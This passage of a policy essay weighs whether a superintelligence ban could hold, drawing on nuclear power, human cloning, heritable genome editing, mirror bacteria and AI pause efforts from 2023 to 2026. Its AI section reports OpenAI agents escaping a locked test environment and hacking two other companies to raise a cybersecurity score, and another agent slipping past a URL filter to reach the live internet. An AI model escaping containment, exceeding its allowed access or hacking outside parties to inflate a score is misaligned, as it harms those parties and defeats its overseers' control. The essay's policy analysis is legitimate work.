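International comparisons conflict on how much fear of accidents mattered. Makarin and colleagues found that growth in the number of nuclear plants fell immediately and permanently after Chernobyl, mainly in democracies. They argue that fossil fuel companies exploited the public's fear. In the United States, these companies increased their campaign donations after the accident, and members of Congress who received the money became more likely to vote against nuclear power. In Britain, members of Parliament sponsored by mining unions spoke against nuclear power much more often after the accident.

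The study is convincing about the lobbying but less so about the size of its effect. American utilities had placed their last order for a new plant eight years before Chernobyl, and by 1986 they were finishing plants ordered before 1974, so the number of new plants would have collapsed soon afterwards even without the accident. The lobbying shows that opponents of nuclear power had a rich industry on their side, whereas it is hard to name an industry that would gain as much from a ban on superintelligence.

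Brutschin, Cherp and Jewell (2021), in *Failing the formative phase*, studied when 79 countries connected their first large commercial reactor to the grid. The best predictors were the size of the economy, growth in electricity demand, dependence on imported energy and closeness to a country that sold reactors. Accidents played only a minor role. By the early 1990s, few countries without reactors had both fast-growing demand and the means to build one. This is good evidence that most countries without nuclear power never really turned it down. It is much less informative about countries like Germany, which already had reactors and chose to close them.

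### The countries that kept building

While Germany was closing reactors, China was building them faster than anyone else. IntelliNews' *Nuclear generation hits fresh record as Asia drives expansion* puts China's nuclear capacity at 64 GW, with about 42 GW more under construction. Its reactors generated 448 terawatt-hours in 2025, about 5 percent of its electricity. The government missed its 2025 target of 70 GW, but according to the World Nuclear Association it now aims for 110 GW by 2030. In the summer of 2026 it approved eight more reactors, and China's capacity passed that of France for the first time, as IntelliNews' *China expands nuclear build as capacity overtakes France* (2026) reported.

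China also builds reactors much more cheaply. World Nuclear News' *Ten new reactors approved in China* put the planned investment in ten reactors at $27.4 billion, or about $2.7 billion each. Vogtle's two reactors were originally estimated at $14 billion in total but ended up costing more than $15 billion each. This compares a Chinese budget with an American final cost, and Chinese workers earn less, but a gap that wide suggests that reactors are expensive in America partly because of how Americans regulate and build them. South Korea's experience supports this, since AEI's *Can America build nuclear again* reports that construction costs there fell by about 40 percent from the first reactor to the most recent. Eash-Gates and colleagues caution that independently verified costs from China and South Korea are scarce.

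Worldwide, nuclear power has stagnated but not disappeared. RenewEconomy, an Australian news site, reported that 404 reactors were operating at the start of 2026, down from a peak of 438 in 2002, and that construction began on eleven reactors in 2025, nine of them in China. Nuclear power's share of the world's electricity has fallen from 17.5 percent in 1996 to 9 percent, according to *World Nuclear Industry Status Report 2025 Nuclear energy worldwide in decline* (Brinkman 2025). The share fell because other sources grew faster. Reactors generated a record 2,702 terawatt-hours in 2025.

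### Reversals

The United States is trying to revive three plants that their owners had shut down: Palisades in Michigan, Duane Arnold in Iowa and the undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island. Their combined capacity is 2.25 GW. *US is reviving shuttered nuclear plants to meet growing electricity demand* (McDermott, 2026) reports that the federal government is lending up to $4.4 billion for the work. Nobody is known to have restarted a commercial reactor after beginning to decommission it.

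Data centers are a large part of the reason the three plants are being revived. Microsoft has agreed to buy power from Three Mile Island for 20 years and Google from Duane Arnold for 25, according to Dalrymple, an editor at the magazine *New Energy World*. The plants had closed largely because their electricity was too expensive, so their revival is an example of companies quickly returning to a technology once it becomes profitable, rather than of a society abandoning its restraint.

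Some countries have reversed decisions to give up nuclear power. After a referendum in 1980, Sweden's parliament decided to close every reactor by 2010, but in 2010 it voted to let companies replace them. Belgium passed a law in 2003 to phase out nuclear power and repealed it in 2025, although three of its reactors closed that year. Italy's cabinet approved a draft law in 2025 to allow reactors again, despite two referendums against nuclear power. Worries about gas supplies and carbon emissions drove the recent changes in Europe more than AI did. In each case, a government reconsidered when nuclear power came to seem more valuable, as one would expect if the inevitability objection were correct.

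Austria's ban is the main exception. It has lasted 48 years, through oil shocks, a gas crisis and the whole debate about climate change.

### National refusals and a worldwide ban

About 30 countries run reactors, so the world has not given up nuclear power. But no group of governments ever tried to ban it worldwide, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognizes its members' right to peaceful nuclear energy. Each country decided for itself, and those that refused nuclear power had no treaty to stop the others. Their failure to stop it is therefore weak evidence of how a worldwide ban would have fared.

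The refusals count against the assumption that people will build any valuable technology they are free to build. Germany had working reactors and Austria had a finished one. Both countries could afford to run them and faced no foreign threat if they did. Both still refused nuclear power, and Austria has done so for two generations.

However, these countries could refuse nuclear power without great loss because they could burn coal and gas, build wind farms, or import electricity, some of it from reactors across the border. Italy has bought French nuclear power for decades. Their neighbors also gained no decisive advantage from running reactors, so the competition that Dafoe describes put little pressure on these countries. If superintelligence is worth the trillions of dollars a year that Amodei expects from AI, a country that was alone in refusing it would fall behind much faster than Austria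 did.

Rejecting nuclear power on their own also gave Austrians limited protection. In 1986, eight years after they voted not to start up the Zwentendorf nuclear plant, rain brought fallout from Chernobyl down on the Austrian Alps, though most of Chernobyl's fallout landed much closer to the reactor.

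## Human cloning, heritable genome editing and mirror bacteria

Voters and governments turned down nuclear power, often against the wishes of the people who built and ran reactors, but scientists themselves did much to hold back human cloning, heritable genome editing and mirror bacteria, whose molecules would be mirror images of those in natural bacteria. No worldwide treaty specifically bans any of these technologies. Yet nobody has credibly claimed to have cloned a person, the first scientist to edit babies' genes went to prison, and the researchers who once hoped to build mirror bacteria seem to have stopped. People who think superintelligence is inevitable can reply that these technologies were never very tempting, and much of the evidence supports that reply.

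### Human cloning

To clone a mammal, scientists replace an egg's nucleus with one from a cell of the animal they want to copy, then transfer the resulting embryo to a surrogate mother. In 1996 this method produced Dolly, a Scottish sheep and the first mammal cloned from an adult's cell. She was the only success in 277 attempts. When her makers announced her birth the next year, many people expected somebody to clone a human soon.

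Scientists in Shanghai announced the first monkeys cloned in this way 21 years later. They achieved six pregnancies in 21 surrogates using cells from a fetus, and two healthy babies were born. Copying a living adult would require adult cells. When the scientists used cells from adult monkeys, 22 of 42 surrogates became pregnant, but only two babies were born and both soon died.

Human cloning therefore looks possible, but at present it would be dangerous. Scientists in Oregon reported in 2013 that they had cloned human embryos and taken stem cells from them, but nobody has shown that such an embryo can become a healthy child. If human pregnancies went as well as those in the better of the two monkey experiments, a clinic would need about ten surrogates for each healthy baby, and most of the pregnancies would fail.

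Some people would want to clone humans anyway. Pet owners pay tens of thousands of dollars for copies of dead dogs and cats, and some bereaved parents would presumably pay far more for a copy of a child. Cloning would also let infertile people have a genetically related child. In December 2002 Clonaid, a company linked to a religious movement that believes extraterrestrials created human life, announced the birth of a cloned girl. The company never let independent scientists test her DNA, and nobody has produced a credible case since. Someone could conceivably have cloned a child in secret, because the child would look like any other, but the work would have involved so many egg donors, surrogates and doctors that somebody would probably have talked.

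Human cloning is closer to being a forgone technology than guns or nuclear weapons are. Several countries have the necessary skills, some people would pay for a clone, and everyone able to make one seems to have abstained for almost three decades. But few people want a clone badly, since most of those who struggle to have children can use ordinary fertility treatment. The procedure is also difficult, which partly explains the abstention, so cloning is only modest evidence that people can resist something valuable.

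### The cloning treaty that failed

Governments tried to ban human cloning by treaty but produced only a non-binding declaration. The UN General Assembly adopted the *United Nations Declaration on Human Cloning* on 8 March 2005 by 84 votes to 34, with 37 abstentions, so fewer than half of the 191 member states voted for it. Voice of America reported that several countries immediately said they would ignore it.

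These governments all wanted to ban cloned babies, but after four years of debate they still disagreed about cloning embryos for stem cell research. The United States and a number of mainly Catholic countries wanted to ban that too, while other countries hoped it would lead to medical treatments. The supporters of a total ban won the vote, but the dispute probably prevented a binding treaty against cloned babies. Negotiations over superintelligence could fail in the same way if governments all opposed superintelligence but couldn't agree on less capable systems, such as those with the precursor traits listed in the Sanders-Casar bill.

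The vote also allows an unusually clean comparison, because both kinds of cloning begin with the same laboratory technique. Governments readily agreed to give up the use that few people wanted, but many refused to give up the one that might lead to new treatments.

Restraint on human cloning did not depend on the declaration. The Council of Europe had already adopted a binding protocol against cloning human beings in 1998, though only some European countries joined it. Many other countries passed their own laws. The United States has never passed a federal law against reproductive cloning, but no American clinic has produced a cloned baby.

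### He Jiankui's edited babies

Heritable genome editing changes the DNA of an egg, a sperm or an early embryo, so the person who develops from it can pass the change to descendants. It became practical in the 2010s with CRISPR, a tool that lets scientists cut DNA at a chosen place. In October 2015 a UNESCO committee on bioethics accepted gene editing to prevent or treat disease, but not changes that descendants would inherit. It warned that these would "renew eugenics", as UN News (2015) reported. That December, the organizers of an international summit in Washington concluded that it would be irresponsible to use heritable editing in patients before researchers had settled the safety questions and society broadly agreed to it, but they had no power to punish anyone who went ahead.

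At the second summit, in November 2018, the Chinese scientist He Jiankui said he had gone ahead and used CRISPR on the embryos of twin girls, Lulu and Nana, to make them resistant to HIV (Foong, 2025, *Call for a 10-Year Moratorium on Heritable Human Genome Editing*). A third edited child was born later. The fathers he recruited had HIV, but fertility doctors could already prevent them from infecting their children by washing the sperm. Editing therefore exposed the babies to a risk of unintended genetic damage for very little benefit.

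A Chinese court convicted He Jiankui of practicing medicine illegally, and China tightened its laws. *The Likely Future of Heritable Human Genome Editing* (Foong, 2025) summarizes a talk by Stanford law professor Henry Greely, who noted that people had seen He as both a hero and a villain. He Jiankui served three years in prison and has since returned to gene editing research, without support from the Chinese government.

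He Jiankui's defection showed that scientists' disapproval could not stop a colleague who had a laboratory and parents willing to take part. Nobody can fully reverse his edits, because the three children may one day pass them on. But other scientists did not rush to follow him. Denis Rebrikov, a Russian biologist, said in 2019 that he wanted to edit embryos too, but Russian health officials called the idea premature, and he never announced a pregnancy.

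Other scientists had little reason to copy He Jiankui. His edits did not reproduce the natural mutation that protects some people from HIV, and no journal published his report on the twins. He lost his university post and went to prison. China gained nothing its rivals needed to match, so the competition Dafoe describes never started.

### Companies and calls for a moratorium

In 2019 several leading scientists responded to the scandal by calling in *Nature* for a global moratorium. They wanted countries to agree not to allow pregnancies with edited embryos "unless certain conditions are met", according to BioEdge's *Scientists split over value of moratorium on editing the human germline*. Francis Collins, who then ran the US National Institutes of Health, strongly backed the idea, but other researchers opposed it, and governments never adopted it.

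By 2025 investors had become interested in embryo editing. Two American startups, Manhattan Genomics and Preventive, said they were researching how to use it to prevent inherited diseases, and Preventive had raised about $30 million. In May 2025 three societies that represent researchers and companies in gene and cell therapy called for a ten-year worldwide halt to heritable genome editing. The Alliance for Regenerative Medicine's *Leading Gene and Cell Therapy Organizations Call for a 10-year Moratorium* (2025) traces the call to a conference in Washington that March. The International Society for Cell & Gene Therapy (ISCT, 2025) said that scientists lacked evidence that the technique was safe, that few patients would need it as other therapies improved, and that there was no worldwide ethical consensus.

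The societies repeated the call that November, after news reports about companies trying to make heritable editing seem normal. ISCT's *Global Scientific Consortium Reaffirms Position on Human Heritable Genome Editing* (2025) rejected the argument that heritable editing should proceed because "the technology is ready". The societies' members develop gene therapies that patients do not pass on to their children. They have a commercial interest in restraint, because another scandal over edited babies could turn the public against their products.

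Fierce Biotech's *Gene editing leaders call for 10-year suspension of heritable human genome editing* describes the proposal as an extension of the earlier moratorium. Either version is a pause that would end after ten years or once scientists met certain conditions. Two of the societies' reasons could also weaken with time, since researchers may make the technique safe and people may get used to it, as they did to in vitro fertilization. The abstention so far has lasted while the technique was too risky for most parents to want. If it continues after heritable editing becomes safe and attractive, it will be much stronger evidence against the inevitability objection.

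Since the end of 2015, Congress has used its annual spending laws to stop the Food and Drug Administration from considering trials that would start a pregnancy with an edited embryo. An American company could still look for a country with looser rules.

### The warning about mirror bacteria

Many molecules can exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands. All known life builds its proteins from left-handed amino acids and its DNA from right-handed components. A mirror bacterium would be built from the mirror images of these molecules. Nobody has made one, but Kalra, Nicotra and colleagues think scientists might be able to make one in 10 to 30 years (*A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life*, 2026).

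Until recently, a few scientists wanted to make mirror bacteria, partly out of curiosity and partly because the bacteria might manufacture mirror molecules, which could serve as long-lasting drugs. In 2019, the US National Science Foundation awarded two grants, worth nearly $4 million in total, to design and build mirror cells, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Mirror Life* (2025).

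In December 2024, 38 scientists asked in *Science* that nobody build mirror organisms. Creating mirror bacteria had been a long-term goal for some of them, and most had at first doubted that the danger was serious. They reasoned in *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024) that immune systems recognize ordinary bacteria largely by the shapes of their molecules, and might fail to recognize mirror bacteria. The viruses and other predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check might fail to control them too. A mirror bacterium could then spread like an invasive species and cause lethal infections in people, animals and plants.

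The scientists thought safeguards could fail, because laboratories could have accidents and other people could remove any weakness the makers had built into the bacteria. Medicines might protect some patients but not whole ecosystems. Mirror bacteria offered little benefit to weigh against these risks, because chemists can make mirror molecules without them.

Adamala and colleagues admitted that their analysis was uncertain and invited others to challenge it. They want no one to create mirror organisms "unless compelling evidence emerges" that these would not be extraordinarily dangerous, so they are also asking for a pause, though it might never end. The Congressional Research Service reported that some researchers thought it unwise to call for a moratorium so long before anyone had shown that mirror life was feasible or documented a threat.

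The warning nevertheless seems to have worked quickly. Two people who helped write it later reported in Think Global Health that, to their team's knowledge, all research toward creating mirror bacteria had stopped. Cuéllar, Hinderstein and Relman (2025), in *Prevention Beats Nonproliferation*, also knew of nobody pursuing it, but Relman had helped write the warning, so this is not independent confirmation. A hidden project is possible but would be expensive. Cuéllar and colleagues estimate that $500 million to $1 billion might make mirror bacteria achievable in less than ten years, and the two American grants totaled less than 1 percent of the lower figure.

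The scientists gave up their goal because of a theoretical argument about something that did not exist. This weakens the common view that people will not accept limits on a technology until it has caused a disaster. But the field was tiny, and its members could continue almost all their other work.

### What institutions have decided

Nearly 100 researchers, funders and policymakers signed a similar statement after a meeting at Asilomar, California, in February 2025. Germany's Central Committee on Biological Safety examined the scientists' analysis and supported its main findings. The World Health Organization's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) lists few foreseeable benefits "beyond satisfying scientific curiosity and technical ambitions". The UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board recommended, in its brief *Mirror Life*, a global forum to agree on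 red lines before anyone can build a mirror organism.

The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), issued on 20 July, prohibits federal funding for a category of dangerous research that includes creating mirror organisms. Institutions that receive federal funds must also report such work when somebody else pays for it. Researchers who fail to recognize and report prohibited work can lose their grants and become ineligible for new ones for up to five years. But the policy does not outlaw mirror bacteria, and according to a footnote, stopping this kind of research nationwide would require further legislation.

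Two days after the policy came out, Ireland (2026) wrote in *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* that preventing mirror life was proving harder than readers might think, even though nearly all the experts opposed creating it. One difficulty is deciding which related research to restrict. Cuéllar and colleagues note that the red lines are still unclear and that some scientists may want to protect their own work, even if it would help somebody create mirror bacteria.

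Permitted research could erode the restraint on creating mirror bacteria, as Bostrom's conjecture predicts. In July 2026 Kate Adamala, the first author of the warning, announced that her team had made simple synthetic cells that feed, grow and reproduce (Zimmer and Hernandez, The New York Times, 2026). The cells are made of ordinary molecules, and the warning had explicitly supported most research of this kind. The National Academies' *Supporting Responsible Innovation of Synthetic Cells* (2026) also found that synthetic cells generally bring no fundamentally new category of risk. But the Congressional Research Service describes building an ordinary cell from nonliving parts as a first step toward building a mirror one.

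Mirror bacteria are not yet an example of a forgone technology, because nobody can build them. Scientists and governments have shown that they can agree on restraint before a technology is feasible, but they have not had to keep to it when a laboratory could build the bacteria within a year. Starting early still has a practical advantage, because no country or company has a mirror bacterium to give up. Cuéllar and colleagues contrast this early start with the 1946 talks on atomic energy, which began after one country already had the bomb.

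### How scientific norms restrain research

Grace cites human genetic modification as a technology that countries have barely pursued, even without explicit coordination. She suggests that stigma can substitute for an agreement. People avoid an act because others would condemn it, and some condemn it mainly because they fear criticism for staying silent. Such a norm can last even if only a minority believes in the reasons for it.

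Stigma is powerful in academic science because researchers depend on one another's approval. A biologist who edits babies' genomes may lose their job, as He Jiankui did, and then struggle to find collaborators. Funders can refuse to fund the work, as the warning about mirror bacteria asked them to. Journals can refuse to publish it, which removes much of the reward for being first. They are stricter about this than in 1939, when Joliot's team published its neutron results even though Szilard had asked it not to.

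These pressures have much less effect on people who do not need an academic career. A startup can raise money from investors, keep its results private and hire staff who share its aims, so governments have to step in. He Jiankui's prison sentence probably did more than open letters to discourage imitators in China. The scientists who warned about mirror bacteria likewise wrote in Think Global Health that "scientific self-restraint is not enough", because an extremist group might one day try to make the bacteria.

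Frontier AI companies resemble the startups more than the universities. They pay for their own research and can announce a new system without a journal's approval. People who disapprove may still refuse to work for them, but grant conditions and peer review would do little to enforce a ban.

### How much was there to gain?

Scientists have also paused research that later proved very valuable, and those pauses were short. In the 1970s, biologists who had learned to combine DNA from different organisms called for a moratorium until they could assess the risks. At a conference at Asilomar in 1975, they decided to resume under strict guidelines, and the technique became the basis of the biotechnology industry. In 2012, researchers declared a 60-day halt to some bird flu experiments, and the American government later wrote rules for such work. Neither group had promised to stop for good, and the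 biologists of 1975 had come to think the danger was manageable. Still, these pauses fit the view that scientists return to a technology when it is useful enough.

Grace argues that genetic modification would make countries more competitive, which would make their restraint more impressive. It may do so over several generations, but that gives a government little incentive now. Thousands of genetic variants each have a tiny effect on traits such as intelligence, and scientists do not know which edits would make a person much more capable. Even if they did, a country that began in 2026 would wait until the 2040s for its first edited adults. Few leaders would risk a scandal for an advantage that would come long after they left office. By contrast, a company or an army can put a better AI system to use within months.

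Competitive pressure to use heritable genome editing may affect families before it affects governments. If wealthy parents could safely buy their children protection from heart disease, or a few extra points on an exam, other parents would worry about their own children falling behind. This would be a smaller-scale version of the competition Dafoe describes, and it is the most plausible way for the present restraint on heritable editing to fail.

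There was almost nothing to gain from mirror bacteria, because an organism that infected people everywhere would also threaten the country that released it. People disagree much more about whether superintelligence would harm its builder in the same way. A single violation could defeat a ban on either mirror bacteria or superintelligence, whereas He Jiankui's experiment affected only three children.

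The value that people see in a technology can also change. In 2019 a government agency put nearly $4 million into research on mirror cells, and seven years later the same government refused to fund them. The researchers had looked harder at what they were trying to make and decided they didn't want it, even though nobody had discovered a better product. AI developers could in principle do the same, but they would have more to give up. The mirror biologists could go back to working on drugs and synthetic cells, whereas OpenAI's founders started the company to build AI that outperforms people.

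## Attempts to slow frontier AI, 2023 to December 2026

Since 2023, people inside and outside the AI companies have asked them to slow down. The companies' responses are evidence of whether developers can hold back from something they are able to do and want to do. An open letter requested a pause in March 2023, but none of the leading laboratories observed it. In August and September 2026, OpenAI twice stopped training some of its most capable models over safety concerns. Dario Amodei, who had called a slowdown untenable in January, began to ask for one. OpenAI did hold back, but only for days or weeks, and it went on releasing more capable models.

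### The 2023 letter

On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, which later organized the *Statement on Superintelligence*, published an open letter called *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. The signatories asked every AI laboratory to pause for at least six months the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, which OpenAI had released eight days earlier. They wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not agree quickly.

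No leading laboratory observed the pause, and no government imposed one. Google announced in May that it was training Gemini, its competitor to GPT-4. Elon Musk, who had signed the letter, launched a new AI company, xAI, in July. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in April that the company was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time, but he was describing OpenAI's existing plans, so the company gave up nothing by waiting.

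Like Szilard's plan to keep fission research secret, the letter was a request that nobody could enforce, and any laboratory that stopped had to expect its rivals to continue. Its failure is good evidence that public appeals alone do not stop AI companies, but weak evidence about whether laws would.

Two years later, in *A Cheeky Pint with Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2025), an interview with the businessman John Collison, Amodei still maintained that pausing was "just not possible". He argued that geopolitical adversaries would keep building AI and that he already had "many trillions of dollars of capital" lined up against him when he proposed even slight restrictions. He suggested accepting 9 percent annual economic growth instead of 10 and treating the difference as insurance against AI's dangers. Anthropic had once been more open to stopping. In March 2023, as the person who reposted the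 interview pointed out, the company wrote that the world might need to halt AI progress.

### The employees' letter

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped from a locked testing environment and hacked into at least two other companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs. The agents had been trying to raise their score on a cybersecurity test. Altman had been a leading advocate of faster development, but Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that the breach rattled him. He said developers might have to pace their work so society had time to prepare.

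A week after the disclosure, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published a letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (MLex, *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development*, 2026). The signatories worked at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta, and some were senior executives (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026).

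The letter asked only for the means to slow down if that ever became necessary, so nobody gave anything up by signing. OpenAI endorsed it in a statement reproduced in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, but expected the need to arise "at some point in the future". The letter matters more as a response to Amodei's complaint in January that nobody had a way to enforce a halt. Many of the people whose work an enforcement system would monitor were now asking a government to build one. Mowshowitz argued that without advance preparation, governments and companies would be unable to coordinate later, or would have to do so by much worse means.

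### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI had already restricted its research by then. Right after the Hugging Face breach, it stopped using its frontier models on its research computers for any task that let them run code or reach the internet. It restored limited code execution fairly quickly, then reviewed the remaining work case by case.

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra, a model it had not yet released, had "critical" cyber capabilities. OpenAI defines a critical model as one that can find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI's safety rules, the Preparedness Framework, required it to slow its work on Astra until it had suitable safeguards, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks*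 (2026) suggested that this may have been the first public example of a leading developer slowing a model because of cyber risks. OpenAI still intended to release Astra.

OpenAI gave the details on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It had paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, with no start date, while researchers tested their safeguards on smaller runs. Much other work on Astra was waiting for engineers to move it to more secure systems. The new monitoring needed about 20 percent as much computing power as the work it monitored, and OpenAI wrote that the security measures had caused "great cost and delays".

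OpenAI had the models, staff and computers to continue, and strong reasons to want to. Liu (2026) reported in *OpenAI Pauses Frontier Model Training for Two Weeks*, in the Chinese business outlet Yicai, that OpenAI's second-quarter revenue had grown by 18 percent to $6.7 billion, while its operating loss had widened to $12.3 billion. Anthropic had earned more than $11.5 billion in the same quarter, and some of OpenAI's shareholders were disappointed.

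Some people online doubted OpenAI's explanation. Liu noted their suspicion that companies could use safety as an excuse for a training run that had gone badly, and that outsiders would struggle to tell the difference. Altman said that OpenAI still expected to release new models soon and that the pause would affect only later ones, so it is hard to say how much the company lost. But OpenAI is unlikely to have invented the explanation to protect its image, because it involved announcing that the company's agents had broken into other firms.

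The second pause followed an incident on 20 September. An OpenAI agent practicing searches on a stored copy of the web was supposed to have no access to the live internet, but it found a gap in the filter that controlled which web addresses it could look up, and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI stopped that training run, then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use involving its most capable models until it had confirmed the repair and tested the system for other weaknesses, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). The pause ended on 1 October. KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* reported that the company had by then barred internet access from all frontier training.

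During the second pause, OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It admitted that these documents could not yet be as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

In both pauses, OpenAI gave up something it could have done and wanted to do. The pauses were also in its own interest, because a model that escapes can damage its developer as well as others. An airline that grounds its planes to repair a fault loses money, but it would lose more in a crash, and it intends to fly again. The pauses are good evidence that a company will accept short delays when a danger is concrete and close, but much weaker evidence about whether it would give up a model it considered safe enough to sell.

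OpenAI's own rules delayed Astra but did not keep it off the market. In *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, OpenAI concluded that the model had critical cyber capabilities and described the safeguards it would use for the release. Astra was on sale by 11 September, five weeks after the first warning. It was so popular that OpenAI ran short of computing power and stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan, according to Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*.

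### Amodei's change of position

In 2026, Amodei changed his mind about slowing AI, but not about stopping it. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, written after an Anthropic model had exposed serious cyber risks, he argued that regulators should test frontier models much as they test airplanes and block the release of unsafe ones. He thought AI might soon become dangerous enough to justify harsher measures, but advised against adopting them prematurely.

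In September he called for a slowdown. He wanted companies to give outside evaluators almost the same access as employees, and democratic governments to work with the industry to govern the pace of AI. He also wanted the United States to coordinate with China on safety while continuing to restrict Chinese access to chips. *AI leaders beg*, a December article by Axios, reported that Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, backed the call. Siddiqui reported that Altman had also talked to his staff about coordinating a voluntary pause with rival laboratories. By early December the laboratories had not announced one.

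In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei proposed legislation that would require developers to assess the risks of their models and accept testing, audits and embedded evaluators. It would also put a "speed limit" on AI systems that help to build their successors. Under that limit, a company with a much stronger new model would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to develop the next one.

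Waits of this kind, however long, would only postpone superintelligence, but they add up over several generations of AI. If each generation takes six months to build and the limit adds a full 90 days, ten generations would take about seven and a half years instead of five. The real delay would probably be shorter, because developers could keep working with their older models during each wait, and superintelligence might arrive in fewer than ten generations.

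Amodei considers stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", for three reasons: authoritarian states must not build it first, its benefits are great, and he believes developers can make it safe. Only the first has much to do with inevitability. The other two are reasons not to want a pause even if every government could enforce one. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe safe AI was impossible. If the company kept that promise while its rivals continued, it would be giving up far more than OpenAI did in 2026.

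Anthropic has begun to follow parts of the plan voluntarily. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027*, reported that a 14-day version of the speed limit already applied inside the company. The gap between 14 days and the proposed 60 to 90 is roughly what theories of competition would predict, since a company can accept a longer wait if the law makes its competitors wait too. Amodei also writes that Anthropic has often given up revenue or a substantial part of its lead for its mission, though outsiders cannot easily check how much it gave up.

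The November plan met with a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic, according to *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026). Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called it "regulatory capture", meaning that a company was shaping the rules for its own benefit. Large companies can pay for audits more easily than small ones. But a speed limit would most restrict the companies with the strongest models, and Anthropic is one of them. Its motives would also have little effect on whether the law worked, since a rule that suits one company can still slow all of them.

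### OpenAI's proposal for limits

In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for industry-wide limits on AI development, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*. He proposed perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text, as a shared measure. At each of a series of thresholds, developers would have to show that their safeguards were good enough before going further. OpenAI has not yet said where the first threshold should be or how a company would pass it.

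A week later Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, argued in *People must remain in control of the future* for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, and also called it "imperative to continue building smarter AI". According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), the limits would rise as people became more capable and more confident in the safeguards. Their proposal is a series of pauses with conditions for ending them, and it assumes that developers will eventually build superintelligence.

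OpenAI said that its pause had hurt its competitive position and that a laboratory could fall behind if it held back alone. The same concern kept laboratories from observing the 2023 letter, but OpenAI now gives it as a reason for common rules.

### The United States and China

Amodei's first reason for rejecting a pause depends largely on China. When Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, met in Shenzhen in November 2026, Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were necessary but gave no details. China said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026). The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported that no written statement from the talks contained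 that agreement.

The two governments have at least started to talk, which the United States and the Soviet Union did not do about the hydrogen bomb before they tested it. They had already arranged a hotline for AI incidents after a summit in September. But neither promised in Shenzhen to slow its developers, and a country could keep humans in control of AI, at least on paper, while building it as fast as possible. The talks are therefore not yet evidence that either country would give up a model it wanted.

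### Continued releases and open-weight models

Developers kept releasing stronger models while their leaders called for a slower pace. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 in November, the same month as Amodei's second essay, and OpenAI followed Astra with GPT-6.2 Astra. A company can sincerely want a rule for everyone and still compete until it exists, but no leading company had stayed out of the race by December.

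Trailing companies also limit how long the leaders can pause by themselves. Some of them publish open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka used benchmark scores to estimate that the best of these, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. He estimated that the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind.

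An 11-day pause uses up about an eighth of that lead. If the leading companies stopped for a year and the others kept up their pace, by spring anyone could download models better than the leaders' current public ones. This may exaggerate the danger, because the followers learn from the leaders and might slow down without them, and the leaders have stronger unreleased models. Still, a pause of more than a few months would have to include Chinese developers to slow AI overall.

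No one has yet tried a pause of that kind. OpenAI's two pauses refute the claim that competition makes any slowing impossible, since the company stopped work it wanted to do while its rivals continued. But OpenAI chose when to stop, and it could start again as soon as it was satisfied with its own repairs. A permanent ban would take both choices away from every developer, including those that thought their systems were safe, and no company or government tried anything like that between 2023 and 2026.

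## What the cases have in common and where they differ

OpenAI stopped work on its best models for a few weeks in 2026. Austria has kept its finished reactor switched off for 48 years, and for two centuries Japan's rulers did little to improve their guns. The table compares what builders stood to gain in each case, how easily somebody could have defected, and how the restraint turned out.

| Case | Value to the builder | Advantage over rivals | Cost and able actors | Visibility of violations | Substitutes | Worldwide restraint? | Outcome |
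|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb | Very high | Very large until rivals had it | $2 billion in the 1940s; few countries then, many later | Tests visible, early work hidden | For some countries, American protection | No | Nine countries have it |
| Hydrogen bomb | High | Large but brief | Two countries around 1950 | Tests visible, research hidden | Atomic bombs | No; the rivals never discussed it | Both had it by 1955 |
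| Better guns in Tokugawa Japan | Low in peacetime | Small at home, large against foreigners | Cheap; many lords and gunsmiths | Partial | Matchlocks, bows, swords | No | Japan rearmed after 1853 |
| Biological weapons | Low for nuclear powers, perhaps higher for others | Small | Cheap; dozens of countries | Very low | Nuclear weapons, for those that had them | Yes, by treaty | Treaty in force despite a huge Soviet violation |
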